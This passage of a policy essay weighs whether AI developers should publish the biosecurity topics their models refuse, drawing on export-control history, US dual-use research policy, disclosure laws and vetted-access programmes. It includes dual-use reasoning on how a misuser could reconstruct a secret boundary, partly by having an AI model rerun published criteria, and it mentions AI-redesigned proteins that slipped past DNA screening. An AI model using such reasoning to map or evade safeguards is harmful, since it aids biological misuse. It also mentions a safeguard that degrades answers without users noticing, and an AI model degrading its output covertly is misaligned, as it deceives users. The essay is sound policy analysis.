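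Several of the experts thought that secrecy currently did more damage than openness. One pointed out that companies that make DNA to order have to judge whether an order is dangerous, although the government tells them only some of the sequences it worries about. Another complained that a few people had used information hazards to gain influence over the field. When this expert could check those people's reasoning, they found errors too often to justify so much trust.

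These replies suggest where the disagreement comes from, although they are not a survey and the question was about biosecurity in general rather than the boundaries of AI models. One expert said that concern about dual-use research would be overblown if malicious people were unlikely to try very hard, but admitted to having no good numbers on this. A danger point has no agreed size for the same reason. Even people who share a threat model can disagree about how many people would attempt misuse if they had an idea for it.

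### Disclosure is permanent

The uncertainty matters more because a developer can publish a secret list later but cannot take back a published one. Suppose publication has a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, and a year without outside criticism does 5 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected harm of 10 units, so it would be better to spend the year finding out whether the list is safe to release.

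The hazard can also grow after publication. One expert told 80,000 Hours that a 2004 report from the US National Academies had recommended making all pathogen genetic sequences public. The expert thought the benefits no longer outweighed the risk because DNA synthesis had become more accessible, but didn't know what anyone could do about the sequences already released. Lewis and colleagues advise considering how hazardous information will be in future as well as how hazardous it is today.

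They also warn against trying to make information secret again after its release. A public argument over whether someone should have released it draws attention to it, and misusers can learn from the argument which approaches specialists fear. A developer that published its list and then withdrew it would have the same problem. Changing the boundary would not solve it either. If the developer dropped topic 17 in August, the list it published in June would no longer describe what the model refuses, but would still show what its experts had once thought worth hiding.

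These are reasons to wait, but waiting is useful only if somebody learns something in the meantime. In the numbered example, a year of secrecy would be wasted if nobody examined the 40 entries, because the developer would still face the same 1% risk at the end and would have lost another 5 units of criticism. Secrecy may even prevent people from settling the question, as it nearly did with the supposedly new botulinum toxin.

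## Publishing categories and principles but not the list

A developer can show the public roughly where its hazard boundary lies by publishing the categories that contain restricted topics and the principles it used to choose those topics, without listing the topics themselves. "Virology" is a coarse category because it covers both restricted and permitted topics. A principle is a criterion for restricting a topic, for instance that an answer would substantially help someone make a disease more dangerous. Anthropic published categories of this kind when it named three of the fields in which Fable 5 still falls back to a weaker model.

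The developer's only choice in this design is how fine to make the categories. The options range from a single heading, "biology", to one heading per topic, which would be the same as publishing the itemized list.

### How fine to make the headings

The example of the thousand numbered topics can show how much each setting reveals. Suppose the developer sorts the topics into 20 categories of 50 and announces that four of these categories contain all 40 restricted topics. An outsider can then rule out 800 topics. There are about 2^141 ways to choose 40 topics from the remaining 200, so about 141 of the original 238 bits stay hidden. The chance that a random guess hits a restricted topic rises from 4% to 20%.

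If the developer instead uses groups of five and names the 16 that contain all 40 restricted items, only 80 candidates remain. Half of them are restricted, so a random guess succeeds 50% of the time. About 77 bits stay hidden.

| What the developer names | Bits still hidden | Success rate of one guess | Danger points the misuser can expect | Permitted topics still in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
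| Nothing | 238 | 4% | 0.1 | 960 |
| 4 categories of 50 | 141 | 20% | 0.6 | 160 |
| 16 groups of 5 | 77 | 50% | 2 | 40 |
| All 40 topics | 0 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

The danger points are the invented weights used earlier. The misuser has again read the public control list and crossed off the 30 restricted topics on it. She then has 170 candidates with a total of 100 points under the coarse headings, or 50 candidates with the same total under the fine ones.

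The last column counts topics that the developer permits but that outsiders cannot yet rule out. Moving from the coarse headings to the fine ones lets lawful researchers rule out 120 of these topics, but it also more than triples what the misuser can expect to gain.

The coarse headings reveal 97 bits only if outsiders had no idea where the restricted topics were. Suppose they already knew that all 40 topics fell within four of the 20 categories, but not which four. There are 4,845 ways to choose four categories from 20, so the announcement would reveal only about 12 bits. If they had already worked out which four, it would reveal nothing. Few people would be surprised to learn that a biosecurity safeguard restricts parts of virology. An unexpected heading is riskier because it points misusers to a field they had overlooked, so a developer might do better to merge it into a broader heading.

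### Headings in evaluation reports

AI companies have discussed which headings are safe to name, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published the result in March 2025 as an issue brief, *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The brief covers reports on tests of what models can do in biology, rather than hazard boundaries. But the problem is much the same, since describing a test for dangerous abilities also reveals what the testers feared.

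The Forum sorts information into three tiers. In the public tier, developers state the research question, general methods, main findings and limitations. They also name the scientific domain, and may name a sub-domain such as virology "at a high level". The second tier is for trusted networks, which include government agencies, selected researchers and other developers. It contains fully specified threat models (detailed accounts of how someone might cause harm) and close analysis of the results. If a threat is severe enough, its full threat model should mostly be withheld even from these networks. The third tier, for the developer and a few others who need to act on the information, contains a model's specific weaknesses and details of its training data.

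This arrangement works poorly for someone who wants to contest a restriction, because the public learns which field is a concern, while the reasons for that concern go to people who are unlikely to have been blocked.

The Forum does suggest one disclosure that would help users directly. It says developers may wish to announce that they have left certain material, such as virology, out of a model's training data. Users of a filtered model otherwise get no notice of the omission.

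Most of these recommendations depend on what the tests find. The Forum allows developers to withhold even the sub-domain if naming it would draw attention to a hazard. Some of the experts it consulted wanted developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a developer whose model has crossed a danger threshold might publish little beyond the overall level of risk. If developers applied this approach to their boundaries, the headings would probably become vaguer as models became more capable, which is also when restrictions are likely to affect more people. The Forum calls the tiers preliminary. They reflect the thinking of its member companies, which would have to make the disclosures, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the tiers are right.

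### Sorting data into levels

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026) proposed a scheme that gives explicit principles for its categories. They want governments and research funders to limit access to a narrow set of new pathogen data, which would make it harder to train specialised biological models for harmful purposes. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier appeal for data controls, but that endorsement did not cover this scheme.

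The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 0 covers all data not named in the other levels, which is the vast majority of biological data, and carries no restrictions. The higher levels depend on what an AI system could learn from the data. The level rises as the data relate more directly to what makes a virus dangerous, and as the viruses come closer to being able to cause a human pandemic. Level 4 covers data about variants more dangerous than those found in nature. The controls become stricter with each level, from managed access at level 1 to pre-screening at level 4.

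A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the full definitions, with examples of the data types at each level. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing US policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a standard they consider too vague for non-experts to apply consistently. Yet they use the same phrase to define each of their own restricted levels. They acknowledge that the levels need more work, and want a new Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules that specify virus families, data types and quantities. Such rules would bring the scheme much closer to a published list.

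The right to appeal is most relevant to contestability. A lead scientist would classify her data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would review her decision by a guaranteed deadline. If she disagreed with the committee, she could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues designed this process partly in response to the US National Institutes of Health, whose committees control access to human genetic data. Scientists have complained that some of those committees' decisions seem arbitrary, and scientists have little or no way to appeal them. In an interview for Fordham Now's *Could AI Be Used to Make Bioweapons*, Bloomfield said the expert panel would work with scientists to design the levels, which would let some scientists object before the rules took effect.

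Because the principle behind the levels is public, anyone with a suitable model can test it without knowing any of the secret entries. The scheme assumes that a model needs data about a dangerous property to become good at predicting or designing it. In the companion paper, Bloomfield and colleagues cite two biological models that did worse on virus-related tasks after their developers excluded certain viral data. They also cite models that predict some properties of viruses from genetic sequences alone, and concede that they would have to revise the levels if this worked more generally. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review that predates the scheme, reports that some experts doubt whether excluding pathogen data would greatly limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often use unrelated or widely available data.

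### Publishing what is permitted

A developer can also describe its boundary by publishing what it permits. It could not publish all 960 permitted topics in the numbered example, because anyone could then find the restricted 40 by elimination. Publishing the 800 topics outside the four broad categories would reveal exactly as much as naming those categories. Publishing 500 permitted topics would leave about 197 bits hidden and raise the success rate of a guess from 4% to 8%.

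These figures again assume that outsiders know nothing beforehand. A developer could start by confirming that school biology and routine medicine are not on the list, which would reveal almost nothing because nobody would expect to find them there. Confirmations about specialised topics are sensitive because expert misusers could learn from them.

Some permissions in US export law don't mention topics. *The Critical Technologies Approach* (Fogleman and Viator, 1990) describes a general licence for technical data that covered anything already in the public domain, teaching in catalogue courses and their laboratories, and university research that officials considered fundamental. Each exemption depends on where the information comes from or how people share it, so a misuser who reads them doesn't learn which subjects officials consider sensitive.

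An AI developer could copy the exemption for teaching by promising to answer anything covered in a standard undergraduate course. A student whose question was blocked could then successfully appeal by showing that the topic is on the syllabus. The public-domain exemption would be more dangerous to copy, because a model allowed to combine anything already published might gather the scattered information that someone needs to misuse biology.

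### Examples near the line

Headings and permissions don't explain the most disputed requests, so a developer might add worked examples of borderline cases. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a cautious version of this for benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, in which a report includes one question from the test with hazardous details, such as the name of the virus, removed.

A much larger set of near-boundary material has been public since 2024, when Li, Pan and colleagues released *The WMDP Benchmark*. It contains more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, designed to measure whether a model has knowledge that could help with weapons. To avoid publishing the most hazardous knowledge, the researchers wrote questions about proxy knowledge, such as the precursors and components of the hazardous material, and removed anything they judged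 sensitive. They reasoned that a model with the proxy knowledge probably had the hazardous knowledge too, and that a method that removed the proxy knowledge should also remove the hazardous knowledge.

They then developed such a method, which brought the tested models' scores on the biology questions close to chance while preserving most of their general knowledge. But it also removed introductory virology, which they acknowledged was too much. Those models are long out of date, but any boundary a developer drew around proxies would have the same problem, because the proxies are partly ordinary science, and the people who use that science lose it along with the hazardous material. Publishing proxies also carries a risk, because a patient reader can look for what more than a thousand biology questions have in common.

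A developer would need only a few examples to explain its boundary, each with a verdict and the reasoning for it. One might explain why the model will describe a topic to a class but won't write a laboratory protocol for it. How much an example reveals depends heavily on its topic. A verdict of "blocked" on topic 17 would give the novice from the earlier calculation her 55 danger points. The same verdict on one of the 30 topics from the public control list would explain the distinction equally well and give her none. These safe examples are less useful to a critic, however, because specialists already agree on that part of the boundary.

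### Whether a heading is enough to argue with

Supporters of publishing only categories can argue that a user doesn't need the list to contest a restriction, because she can dispute the reason given for the category. If a developer tells her that it restricts part of a field because answers could help someone make a disease more dangerous, she can reply that her question is unrelated to that risk, or that the category is far broader than the risk justifies.

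Suppose Fable 5 diverts the vaccine researcher's request on topic 17, and Anthropic tells her that the request falls under "virology". She knew that when she wrote it, and she still can't tell whether a rule, the safety margin or a classifier error caused the diversion. If she objects that virology is a legitimate science, Anthropic can truthfully answer that it restricts only some virology. To argue that topic 17 is harmless, she has to guess what harm Anthropic has in mind.

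The principle would help her more, because she could explain why her experiment would not make anything more dangerous, and a reviewer might agree. But specialists may have restricted topic 17 because of a non-obvious connection to something else, and the Forum would keep that kind of detail within trusted networks. Her explanation would then be good but would not address the actual reason for the restriction.

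Published categories are more useful to people who object to the whole rule. Six weeks after the Biosecurity Data Levels appeared in *Science*, a University of Virginia blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), applied them to the early months of 2020. Its author concluded that the scheme might have restricted much of the early research on the new virus, including the kind of data vaccine designers were using before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. The scheme allows exceptions during outbreaks, but the author doubted that a panel could grant them quickly enough while nobody knew how far the virus would spread.

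The author made this objection from the published proposal alone, before any board had classified anything, but could place the data only at level 3 "or even" level 4. The definitions were clear enough for the author to find a general problem, but not to determine how the rules would treat a particular dataset, which is what an individual researcher needs to know.

Even very precise categories would leave two of the five conditions for contestability unmet, because they provide neither a reviewer who can change the result nor a reply to the person who objects. The Biosecurity Data Levels would meet both conditions through the appeals process. A developer that published only headings would have to add a similar process.

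### Vague headings and lawful research

A vague heading can deter people from work that the developer would have allowed. In the numbered example, the four broad categories leave 160 permitted topics in doubt. A scientist planning a two-year project on one of those topics might choose a different topic or a different model without sending a request that the safeguards would have accepted.

The US government faced this problem with its Militarily Critical Technologies List, an inventory of technologies that could give an adversary a significant military advantage. The Defense Department compiled it in 1980 and at first kept it secret. *U.S. Lists Technology Export Curbs* (Halloran, 1984) reported that the department released a version in November 1984 because secrecy had made the list less useful and had "raised unjustified fears" among academics and the public about its scope. The public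 version went beyond headings, giving specific items under 20 categories of know-how, but it left out cryptography, nuclear power, and the military rationale for every item.

Scientists also could not see much of the detail in the list. Fogleman and Viator reported that the unclassified version had 243 pages, while the classified one had more than 700, plus another 10,000 pages of supporting documents. Officials could judge scientists' work against material the scientists could not consult, and could also restrict technologies that were not on the list. Fogleman and Viator argued that scientists, who could go to prison for breaking the export rules, would hold back ideas they might lawfully have published. They also noted that agencies had come to define the controls more narrowly, and that public confrontations over the publication of research appeared to have ended. A vague AI boundary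 should deter people less than the export rules did, because a blocked user of Fable 5 only gets a weaker model.

The list was also too broad for many of the officials who were supposed to use it. According to *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, export officials had complained since 1982 that it was not specific enough to help them decide on individual licences. They relied on their own experts instead. Defense officials who protect weapons from tampering also wanted more specific entries, but said that the department would then have to classify the document. Only the agency that tracked industrial espionage was content with broad descriptions, because it used them to sort the technologies that foreign spies were targeting. The list was also out of date. The department stopped updating it in 2011 for lack of money and took the public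 version offline. Two years after its report, GAO found that the department had still not finished evaluating the list or its possible replacements.

The espionage analysts wanted to see general patterns, while the licensing officials had to decide particular cases. A blocked researcher also faces a particular case, so finer headings would help her as they would have helped the officials. The usual objection is that finer headings leak more information, and the numbered example supports it.

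A developer could also mix fine and broad headings, naming the 30 restricted topics already on the public control list and covering the other ten with the four broad headings. An unnamed topic under those headings would then have a 6% chance of being restricted (10 out of 170) instead of 20%, so researchers would have less reason to avoid it. The misuser could still expect only 0.6 danger points, because she had already crossed off the 30 named topics.

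This would not help the vaccine researcher, because topic 17 is one of the ten. It also assumes that confirming a publicly controlled topic does no harm, which would be wrong if the confirmation revealed one of the model's strengths.

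## Publishing the decision procedure but not its result

A developer can also publish how it draws its hazard boundary but keep the boundary itself secret. A toxicologist would then know who judged her field, by what standard and on what evidence, but not which topics they restricted. Anthropic has disclosed fragments of its procedure. For example, it announced that it had consulted experts when it rewrote its classifier constitution, but did not say how it weighed their advice.

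### The parts of a procedure

A decision procedure has at least six parts, and a developer can publish any of them without the others.

| Part | What an outsider can challenge | What it might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Missing expertise, conflicts of interest | A sensitive field, if the panel includes an unexpected specialist |
| The criteria | A standard that is too broad or aimed at the wrong harm | Much of the list, if the criteria are precise |
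| The evidence consulted | Faulty or outdated tests, neglected research | Which of the model's abilities worried the developer |
| How the panel settles disagreement | A rule that lets one cautious member overrule the rest | Almost nothing |
| How the developer measures errors | Mistakes that it does not count | Roughly where the blocks fall |
| How often it reviews the boundary | Entries that have outlived their reasons | Almost nothing |

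Some public bodies already disclose who decides. In a draft biosafety policy, NIH (2026), the US government's medical research agency, proposed that every institution it funds for work with biohazards keep its biosafety committee's current roster on its website. The institution would also have to make information about its procedures available.

Disclosing the evidence lets outsiders object that a boundary is too loose as well as too tight. Anthropic describes its tests in system cards. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* used these descriptions to examine how the company had assessed whether that model could replace or meaningfully speed up expert researchers in chemical and biological weapons work. The newest automated test for this that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026, before Anthropic had released even Mythos 5. They urged the company to develop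 new tests with third parties and to run more evaluations with human participants.

A rule for doubtful cases can fit in one sentence. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reported that when Anthropic could not tell whether scientists were working on weapons or on medicine, it blocked them rather than wait for certainty. This rule does not reveal to a misuser whether a particular topic is blocked. A legitimate researcher can still learn from it that doubt will count against her, and she could argue that doubtful cases should go to a human specialist instead.

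### The rerun dilemma

There is a general argument that publishing a procedure must either give too much away or prove too little:

1. If the criteria are precise and their inputs are public, anyone can rerun the procedure on every candidate topic and recover the list.
2. If the result depends on judgement or secret inputs, outsiders cannot check that the developer followed the procedure.
3. Every procedure falls under one of these two descriptions.

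A developer that publishes its procedure has therefore either published its list as well or is asking people to take its word. If this argument is sound, publishing only the procedure offers nothing that full publication or a bare promise would not. US policy on dual-use research is a good test of the argument because the government has tried both kinds of procedure.

### A rule that anyone could apply

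Until recently, US policy covered only seven types of experiment on a list of dangerous agents. Both the experiment types and the agents were public, so anyone could check whether the policy covered a project. Lewis and colleagues thought that limiting the policy to these lists would miss hazardous work.

Applying the rule took more judgment than the table suggests. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) lists three tests in the 2024 version for work on listed agents. A project had to involve such an agent, be reasonably anticipated to produce one of the seven outcomes, and count as dual-use research of concern, meaning that people could misapply its results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. Specialists could disagree about the last test, so an outsider could work out which projects needed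 a close look, but not always which ones the government would treat as dangerous.

These precise policies still left gaps. According to Atanda and colleagues, the government's own biosecurity advisers acknowledged that the policies had captured only a small fraction of the relevant work. An AI developer that restricted topics using a similar table would give its users a predictable boundary, but an expert could also use the published table to find work the model would still assist with.

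### How cheap a rerun would be

Recovering a list from precise criteria also takes work, because someone has to apply them to each candidate topic. Atanda and colleagues propose a framework that gives an idea of how much work, in an October 2025 preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They wrote it to help the Meselson Center at RAND, a US research organisation, decide which of its own biosecurity findings to publish.

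The leader of a research project answers up to 26 questions, ten while proposing the project and sixteen within eight weeks of its start, and goes through them again at the end. The questions cover who might misuse the information, how badly, and what benefits the world would lose if the centre withheld it. Scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence place the project in a five-by-five matrix. For example, a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 means "intermediate risk", for which the recommendation is to publish the results without the methods or sensitive data. At higher risk levels, the centre would share results only with people who need them, or not do the research.

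Going through the forms once takes about an hour and a half. An expert who adapted them to the thousand candidate topics from the earlier example would need 1,500 hours, or about nine months of full-time work, which would deter most misusers.

A capable AI model could fill in the same forms much faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in those chats for harmful biological content. The thousand topics would need only 26,000 answers, so the volume of work is no obstacle. But checking chats for harmful content is easier than agreeing with a panel of specialists about a borderline topic. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to reconstruct a developer's boundary from its criteria, so the claim that AI makes this easy is an inference. The models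 best able to do it may also refuse, since their developers restrict biology.

Even an imperfect rerun could help a misuser. Suppose that a model correctly flags 36 of the 40 restricted topics but also flags 48 of the 960 permitted ones. A random pick from the 84 flagged topics would be restricted 43% of the time, compared with 4% at the start. After crossing off the topics on the public control list, the misuser could expect about 1.6 danger points, compared with 0.6 from the four broad headings and 2 from the sixteen narrow ones.

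Publishing criteria that produce scores carries a further risk. An attacker who reran them would recover the topics in ranked order, which would be more useful to her than an unranked list. A developer that scores topics internally would do better to publish the questions it asks about each topic than the rules for scoring the answers.

The RAND framework would be hard to rerun exactly because its scores are estimates, and two careful people could give different ones. Atanda and colleagues also warn that the matrix puts a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same band, although the expected harm differs a hundredfold. They therefore treat the matrix as the main consideration rather than the only one, and ask for careful judgement about unlikely catastrophes. All decisions stay inside the centre, so a reader who studies every form still cannot tell whether the centre reached the right answer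 on a given project.

### When the result rests on judgement

The US government has since moved in the same direction. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced the 2024 policy, and the government describes it as a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Its seven outcomes are much like the old ones, but they apply to any harmful biological agent, provided that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". The government will not fund research that meets this definition, and an independent review board must first examine any project that might meet it. The policy covers federally funded science, and most purely computational work falls outside its prohibitions, so it does not specify where AI developers should draw their boundaries.

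ASPR, the US government's preparedness office, introduces the policy on its web page *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, promising "a single, clear standard" in place of subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but applying it still depends on judgement. Research has the "potential" for a dangerous outcome if relevant experts would generally expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", and two experts may well disagree about whether it meets that test. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who writes for a group critical of risky virology, sees this as a strength. His *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* welcomes the case-by-case review because no number of lists can cover everything that biology will produce.

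Scientists bear much of the burden of the uncertainty, as they did under the vague export controls. The lead scientist must attest in writing whether her project meets the definition, and she can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if she fails to recognise and report dangerous research that arises unexpectedly.

According to the rerun dilemma, outsiders should be unable to check a procedure like this one. The U.S. government has nonetheless provided for several partial checks:

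- The review board must name its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.
- It must publish an annual report on its recommendations, leaving out information that would endanger security, privacy or trade secrets.
- It may audit up to 25% of the projects each year whose leaders declared them outside the definition.
- The White House science office may compare a sample of studies to see whether agencies apply the policy consistently.
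- That office must also review the policy at least every four years.

The public could use the names and the annual report to question the board's expertise or its pattern of decisions, while the audits and comparisons would let a second official review individual judgements. These checks would not prove that a particular decision was correct, but they could expose a board that ignored its own rules. The policy gives scientists no way to appeal the board's recommendation, although the board still has to write its procedures and could add one.

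How well these checks work is unknown. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to researchers dated 28 July, gave the government 90 days (until mid-October) to set up the board and 120 days (until mid-November) to publish guidance. Projects already flagged as potentially dangerous were to remain paused until both existed. Scientists could therefore read how the government would decide their cases before the board existed.

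An AI developer could borrow the checks and add one of its own. It could give two expert panels the same 50 topics, keep the topics secret, and publish how often the panels agreed. If they agreed on only 30, critics could reasonably say that the boundary depended on who was on the panel. A developer can use cryptography to prove that it applied one rule to everyone, but not that its experts judged well.

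The dilemma's weakest premise is the remaining one, that a procedure is either precise or a matter of judgement. Most procedures combine the two, and a developer can choose which parts to make precise. It could announce that it restricts everything on the public control list and leave the remaining topics to a panel. That announcement would not help the misuser in the numbered example. Deadlines, quorums and voting rules can also be exact, because they don't affect which topics are restricted.

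The vaccine researcher whose request on topic 17 was blocked could find out that a panel had judged the topic, and she could object to the panel's membership or evidence. But she wants to dispute the panel's reasons for restricting the topic, and those would remain secret.

### Error and appeal statistics

A developer can also publish aggregate statistics on how its procedure performs, such as the false-positive rate for each field and the number of appeals that users file and win. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) warns that filters may block legitimate scientific queries at a high rate, but gives no figure. With a published rate for each field, a virologist could show that legitimate queries in her field are blocked more often than in others, without knowing any topic on the list.

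A developer could truthfully publish either of two statistics that give very different impressions of the same classifier. Suppose that users send a million biology requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The classifier blocks 950 of the harmful requests and 9,990 (1%) of the harmless ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests it blocks, is 1%, but 91% of the requests it blocks are harmless.

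Both error rates depend on who decides what counts as harmless. If the developer's own rules restrict topic 17, the developer will count the vaccine researcher's blocked request as a success. The rates measure how well the classifier follows the rules, not whether the rules are right.

Appeals can test the rules if the reviewer has the power to change them. A developer could count separately the appeals it upheld because the classifier made a mistake and those that led it to change a rule. If users won 300 appeals in a year and none led to a rule change, the process would be correcting mistakes without letting anyone contest the boundary. The share of successful appeals is a poor estimate of the overall error rate, because people who appeal are probably not typical of those who were blocked. People also don't appeal against restrictions they cannot see. The Frontier Model Forum's list of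 experimental safeguards includes slowing down or degrading a model's answers without the user noticing, and a developer that did this could report very few complaints.

These totals leak little if the fields are broad and already public. If the developer has not named its restricted fields, a high block rate in one of them would reveal that it is restricted. Small counts are also risky. If a report shows only one appeal in a narrow field, and that appeal was rejected, anyone who knew what it was about could infer that the restriction stands. To avoid this, a developer could merge fields until each has, say, at least 50 appeals. Reporting only once a year would also keep outsiders from matching a sudden change to a particular revision.

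Anthropic's review of the contractor chats shows how informative a few totals can be. According to The Next Web, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

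These numbers let an outsider test the conclusion without identifying any topic. If 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been real misuse disguised as testing, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them about 5% of the time. The sample therefore makes widespread misuse unlikely but cannot rule out a few cases. An outsider still has to trust the staff's reading of the transcripts and Sonnet 5's flagging, since nobody would have read a harmful chat that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

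### Redaction with stated reasons

A developer with a written account of its procedure can publish it with the hazardous passages removed. If the developer marks each gap and gives the reason for it, critics can dispute that reason. A critic might accept "public safety" as grounds for hiding a description of topic 17 but not for hiding how many biologists sat on the panel.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, comes close to requiring this. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and when they revise the document. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the concerns behind it permit, so they can be vague when the reason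 is itself hazardous. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so anyone with the legal power to demand it can still do so during that time.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires less public disclosure than California does. Signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, without having to justify each removal to readers. The European Commission's AI Office receives much fuller versions, so European officials can check more than the public can.

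Outside reviewers can check whether redactions hide anything that matters. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw five passages missing from the public version and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on evidence readers could not see. Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* lists a similar review of the unredacted chemical and biological section by the biosecurity group SecureBio.

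A gap can leak information. If a developer published its 40 topics in numerical order and blacked out the ten most sensitive, a single blank between topics 16 and 19 could only be topic 17 or 18. A misuser who guessed would have an even chance of finding the entry worth 55 danger points. The developer could prevent this by removing the ten entries from the sequence and stating once, at the end, how many it had withheld and why. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a developer to publish such a list, or to answer a user who thinks a redaction is unjustified.

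## Access for vetted researchers

Developers use "access" to mean two things. Access to a capability means that a vetted researcher can use a model with some of its biology restrictions lifted. Access to the boundary means that she can read the itemized list, the classifier constitution or the reasons behind them.

Suppose the vaccine researcher joins a capability programme. The model answers her question about topic 17 and her project goes ahead, but she still has not seen the rule that stopped her. If the developer instead showed her the entry for topic 17, she could explain what was wrong with it, even if the model never answered her question. The programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic have announced for biologists offer only access to capabilities, not to the rules.

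### Programmes that unlock a model

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. According to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI at first accepted only qualified enterprise customers in the United States, then opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September. Applicants must be doing legitimate research with clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI then subjects them to a "qualification and safety review". The announcement explains how to request access, but not how to appeal against a refusal.

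In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI also offers sponsored use of the model to teams building defences such as early-warning systems and screening for DNA orders. Academic, nonprofit and commercial teams from any country can apply. OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners at the same time, again without mentioning appeals.

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives its members Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable. On 27 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. Members get biology safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. In September, R&D World described the programme as invitation-only, and Anthropic was admitting only a set of US organisations. According to Anthropic's *Claude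 Mythos 5.2*, researchers could apply by November, although the company still described its members as vetted organisations. Anthropic keeps members' data for 30 days by default to monitor safety. None of these announcements gives the vetting criteria or a way to appeal.

Anthropic's rules for another programme, which gives scientists free credits, are more explicit. The company puts each application through a biosecurity assessment and calls its decisions "final and binding". These rules don't govern access to Mythos, but they show how Anthropic has treated appeals elsewhere. The company has also allowed for exceptions to its boundary without changing it. When it invited applications for rare-disease research grants, it said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions.

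Carter and Butchello (2026) wrote *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework proposes general rules for who should get access to which tools. It covers tools trained on biological data, such as models that predict protein shapes, rather than general chatbots. Developers would sort their tools into four risk levels and release only the lowest level openly. Users of the other three would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter checks at higher risk levels.

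The checks would also depend on how the user gets access to the model. Someone who downloads the model's weights can copy them, remove the safeguards and pass them on, and the developer cannot get them back. When someone uses the model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor them and close their account. Carter and Butchello would therefore allow lighter checks for hosted access. Google DeepMind already does something similar with AlphaFold 3, its model of protein structure. Anyone can use a hosted version, but only academic and other noncommercial users can download the weights.

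Carter and Butchello want the criteria for legitimacy to be transparent, defensible and consistently applied. A rejected applicant could then argue that she met the published criteria, which is hard when a company gives only broad principles. But their summary of recommendations does not name anyone to hear her appeal. They developed the framework from interviews, case studies and a workshop, and they expect developers to adapt the details.

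Capability access can give a researcher some evidence about the boundary. If the vaccine researcher asks Mythos her question, she might find that everything in the answer is already in her students' textbook, which would be a good reason to drop the restriction.

But the programmes also make such objections less likely. A virologist who has access to Mythos has little reason to complain about Fable. Those who remain blocked will include students and people without a well-known employer, whose complaints a company can more easily ignore. A developer could therefore avoid ever having to defend the rule by giving access to its most expert critics.

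### The Paraphrase Project

No AI developer appears to have opened an itemized list to outside researchers in general. The closest working example of how one could do so comes from the Paraphrase Project, which began in late 2023 and is described in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that the screening systems of DNA synthesis companies missed them. They worked confidentially with those companies and others on a fix, and published the study in *Science* in October 2025, after the fix was in wide use.

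They still had to decide what to do with data and code that a misuser could exploit. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave them conflicting advice. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted to minimise the risk. The researchers published the paper but deposited the sensitive material with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that controls access to it as follows:

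1. A researcher tells IBBIS who she is, where she works and what she wants the material for.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews her request.
3. If the committee approves, she signs an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms.
4. She receives material from one of several tiers, which run from low-risk summaries to critical software.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS can no longer run the system. Microsoft provided an endowment to fund the system permanently.

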